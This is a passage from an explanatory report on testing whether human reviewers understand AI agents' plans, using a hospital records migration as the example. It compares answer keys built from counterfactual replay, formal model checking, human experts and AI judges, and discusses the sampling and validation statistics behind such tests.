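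A script can't show whether the agent would keep to its times, but counterfactual replay, a technique several groups developed in 2026, can. The experimenter restores an agent's run to the moment before one step, changes that step, and lets the agent continue. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent then has to repeat every later step, because each may depend on what came before.

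*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to test how well AI models diagnose other agents' failures. Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed. Each of 13 models read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action for each. Canale and Soulis restored the exact state before the action being replaced, carried out the replacement, and had the original agent try to finish the job five times. As a control, they also repeated the agent's original action five times from the same point. A model's score was the success rate with its replacements minus the success rate with the original actions.

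The control is important. When Canale and Soulis picked a step at random and changed nothing, the agents succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations, even though they had previously failed the same tasks. A tester who changed one condition, ran the agent once and saw it succeed might easily attribute a lucky success to the change.

In one failed run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but its email was missing or incomplete. Seven models proposed a corrected email, and with it the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five without it. Another model proposed changing the amount of a refund one step earlier. With that change the agent failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five without it.

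To find out whether the hospital's agent would postpone the erasure, the tester could repeatedly restore a simulated night at 01:59, with the copying unfinished, and let the agent continue. Five runs would be too few, because an agent that waited in all five might still carry out the erasure as often as 45% of the time (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If the agent waited in all of 59 runs, the limit would fall to 5%.

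Replay can show that a change prevents a failure, but not that the changed step was the original mistake. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount would fix the run. The tester should therefore ask "Would this change prevent the loss?" rather than "Which step is wrong?"

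Some failures, like the ninety-minute gap, result from several steps together. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide responsibility for an outcome among steps. In an example where two steps jointly caused a failure, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility and gave a third step almost none. This was correct, but Shah had built the example with a known cause.

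Replay also requires a system that the tester can restore exactly and a reliable way to check the result. Canale and Soulis could compare every refund to the cent. A hospital that only counted the records on the new servers the next morning would not notice if some of the previous evening's edits had been lost because of the late log.

A successful simulation can also give people too much confidence. The original records plan, for example, works perfectly on a simulated night when no disk fails, but that result doesn't show whether it would work if one did. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who work with software agents and found that they treated test results as guarantees that the agent's code was correct.

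### Answers from a formal model

A formal model can cover the nights that a simulation leaves out. The tester describes each step by what it requires and what it changes, and a program called a model checker searches the possible sequences of events for one that breaks a rule. A suitable rule for the records plan is:

G(moved → (old copy ∨ finished backup))

G means "at every moment", → means "implies" and ∨ means "or". So at every moment after the wards have moved, the old copy or a finished backup must exist. The checker would report that the plan breaks this rule as soon as the agent erases the old copy.

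Formal models can also be used to answer questions about alternatives. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes how to turn a question of the form "Why A rather than B?" into a restriction on the model, so that a planning program has to look for a plan that includes B. For "Why erase before the backup rather than after?", the program would have to put the backup first. It would find no valid plan, which is the answer to inference question 2.

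The weak point is translating the written plan into a formal model. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 translate plans from a standard test set into input for a model checker, which then judged whether each plan was valid. The checker's judgements were right 95.9% of the time, excluding the 6.9% of cases where it gave no usable verdict. GPT-5 did slightly better, at 99.6%, when it judged the plans itself. In some cases, the formal model passed the check but did not fully reflect what the plan was meant to do.

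Their method puts the actions in a fixed sequence. A model of the records plan built that way would show the gap but not that it lasts ninety minutes. It would also leave out the edits that nurses make during the copying, unless somebody added them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports a more discouraging result for a different formal language. On one benchmark, language models nearly always wrote descriptions with correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Newer language models probably do better, but a tester who can't read the formal model can't tell whether it describes the right plan.

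### Answers from experts

Experts can supply knowledge that the written plan leaves out, such as how long a hospital can work from paper records. But they make mistakes, particularly on hard questions.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to re-examine answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong in six sets of physics problems. In the three sets drawn from textbooks and other public sources, 148 of the 152 supposed errors came from faulty questions, answer keys or marking. The other three sets, which physicists had written specially, also had serious problems. In one set on condensed matter, 29 of the 50 questions needed repair.

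These figures overstate how often answer keys are wrong, because the physicists mostly looked at questions that a strong model had failed. But a tester who gets an unexpected answer from a good reviewer is in much the same position. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) compared AI solutions with experts' own solutions to unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Some of the best model's answers looked wrong only because the experts had made subtle errors, which they later corrected.

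The tester should have at least two experts answer the questions without seeing each other's answers or the tester's. Any disagreement is a reason to recheck both the question and the answer key. The questions should have definite answers. "When does the change reach the new servers?" depends much less on taste than "Is step 3 well designed?" When Nias, Aryal and colleagues, in *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, had people rate AI responses on qualities such as how well each response helped the reader understand, the raters agreed only a little more than they would by chance.

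Two experts can also agree because they learned the same habits. Both may assume that an overnight move keeps the old copy for a week, and so never look closely at step 5.

### Answers from another AI

An AI model can write an answer key in seconds and may know more about servers than the available experts. But it may make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the plan, and asking several models reduces this risk less than it might seem.

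Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The average correlation r between their errors was 0.56, and the researchers estimated how many independent judges the panel of n models was worth:

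effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to marking inference questions. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they differed from the human majority about 9% of the time. Those models are older than today's best, but Hossain and colleagues found more shared error among the leading models than among weaker ones.

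The same problem affects marking. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with models built to mark answers against a list of criteria. The two kinds tended to be wrong on the same answers. A hospital that uses AI to mark its reviewers' explanations should have a person read every answer that could lead to a fail.

A tester also shouldn't choose a model to write the answer key just because it explains past failures well. Writing a key for a plan that nobody has run yet is more like watching a run live than diagnosing it afterwards. Canale and Soulis had four models diagnose failed runs afterwards and also watch the same runs as they happened, with one chance to step in. One of the four, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised the agents' success rate by 45.2 points when it knew the run had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it had to notice the trouble for itself.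 The other three showed no reliable difference.

Machine-written answer keys are safest when a person can check them against something fixed. In their study of student programmers, Balepur and colleagues checked samples of the AI-written questions against the students' code. They found that the AI had picked out the wrong function in 2 of the 50 reasoning questions they examined from chatbot users. If nobody has carried out a plan, the tester may have nothing to check the key against.

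### When the sources disagree

The best protection is two sources that are likely to fail in different ways. A simulation with busy wards and a formal model that allows disks to fail would together catch most of the faults in the records plan. Two AI models, or two engineers from the same department, would give less protection.

Reviewers should also be able to challenge the answer key. Bodkin and colleagues include an appeal to a separate board. The hospital could do this on a small scale by having someone other than the tester look at disputed answers. A reviewer who says that the new servers hold the only full copy for thirty minutes, because the backup software makes each patient's record usable as soon as it is written, may know something about the software that the tester doesn't.

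When no source gives a trustworthy answer to a question, the test can't show whether the reviewer understands that part of the plan. But if nobody can say what happens when the copying runs late, the hospital has good reason to rehearse the move, or to have the agent split it into smaller plans, before anyone approves it.

### What a passed test covers

A reviewer can pass the test and still misunderstand a dependency that the tester didn't ask about. Suppose that a larger plan has 40 dependencies and the reviewer misunderstands four of them. If the tester picks six at random, the chance that none of the four comes up is:

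(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) × (31/35) = 0.51

So the test would find nothing wrong about half the time. Bodkin and colleagues similarly calculate how many audits a company needs. If people would fail 10% of audits, 22 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 44 give a 99% chance. If they would fail 25%, the company needs 9 audits for a 90% chance and 17 for a 99% chance.

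Picking the most harmful dependencies makes better use of a short test, but the score is then weak evidence of how well the reviewer understands the rest of the plan. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random for this reason. The hospital could also choose one or two questions in each test at random and combine the results over many plans.

The test also covers only as much detail as the agent put in the plan. "Erase the old copy" could mean deleting the patient records, wiping the disks completely, or running a command that also affects other data on the same machines. A reviewer could answer every question in the table correctly without knowing which of these the agent intends. If the log is on those disks too, wiping them at 02:00 would destroy the only list of the night's edits, and nothing in the six steps rules that out. When a step can't be undone, the tester should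 ask the agent for the exact command and write at least one question about it.

### Has anyone validated such a test?

No published study appears to have validated a test like this on people who approve AI plans. Researchers have tried parts of it in other settings or measured something simpler.

Ghosh and colleagues studied people reviewing AI plans and asked them to rate their own understanding on a five-point scale. They also asked what-if questions, but to make people think more carefully about the plan, not to test them. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a more objective test, in which people who had studied explanations of an AI system answered questions about credit applicants they hadn't seen before, such as whether the system would score an applicant higher or lower if a single detail changed. Unlike a plan, though, a scoring system has no sequence of steps to follow. Bodkin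 and colleagues have not yet tried out their audits and describe their marking criteria as immature.

To validate the test, a hospital or a research group would have to show that the scores predict how well people later review plans. They could give the test to a group of reviewers and then, over several months, record which flawed plans each person caught and which sound ones they rejected. If the test predicted performance about as well as tests of situation awareness do, with a correlation of 0.26, a study would need about 114 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. Few hospitals have that many, so several would have to work together or use simulated plans.

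The researchers should also compare the test with simpler predictors, such as recall scores and years of experience, because the full test might take an hour, while asking about experience takes one question.
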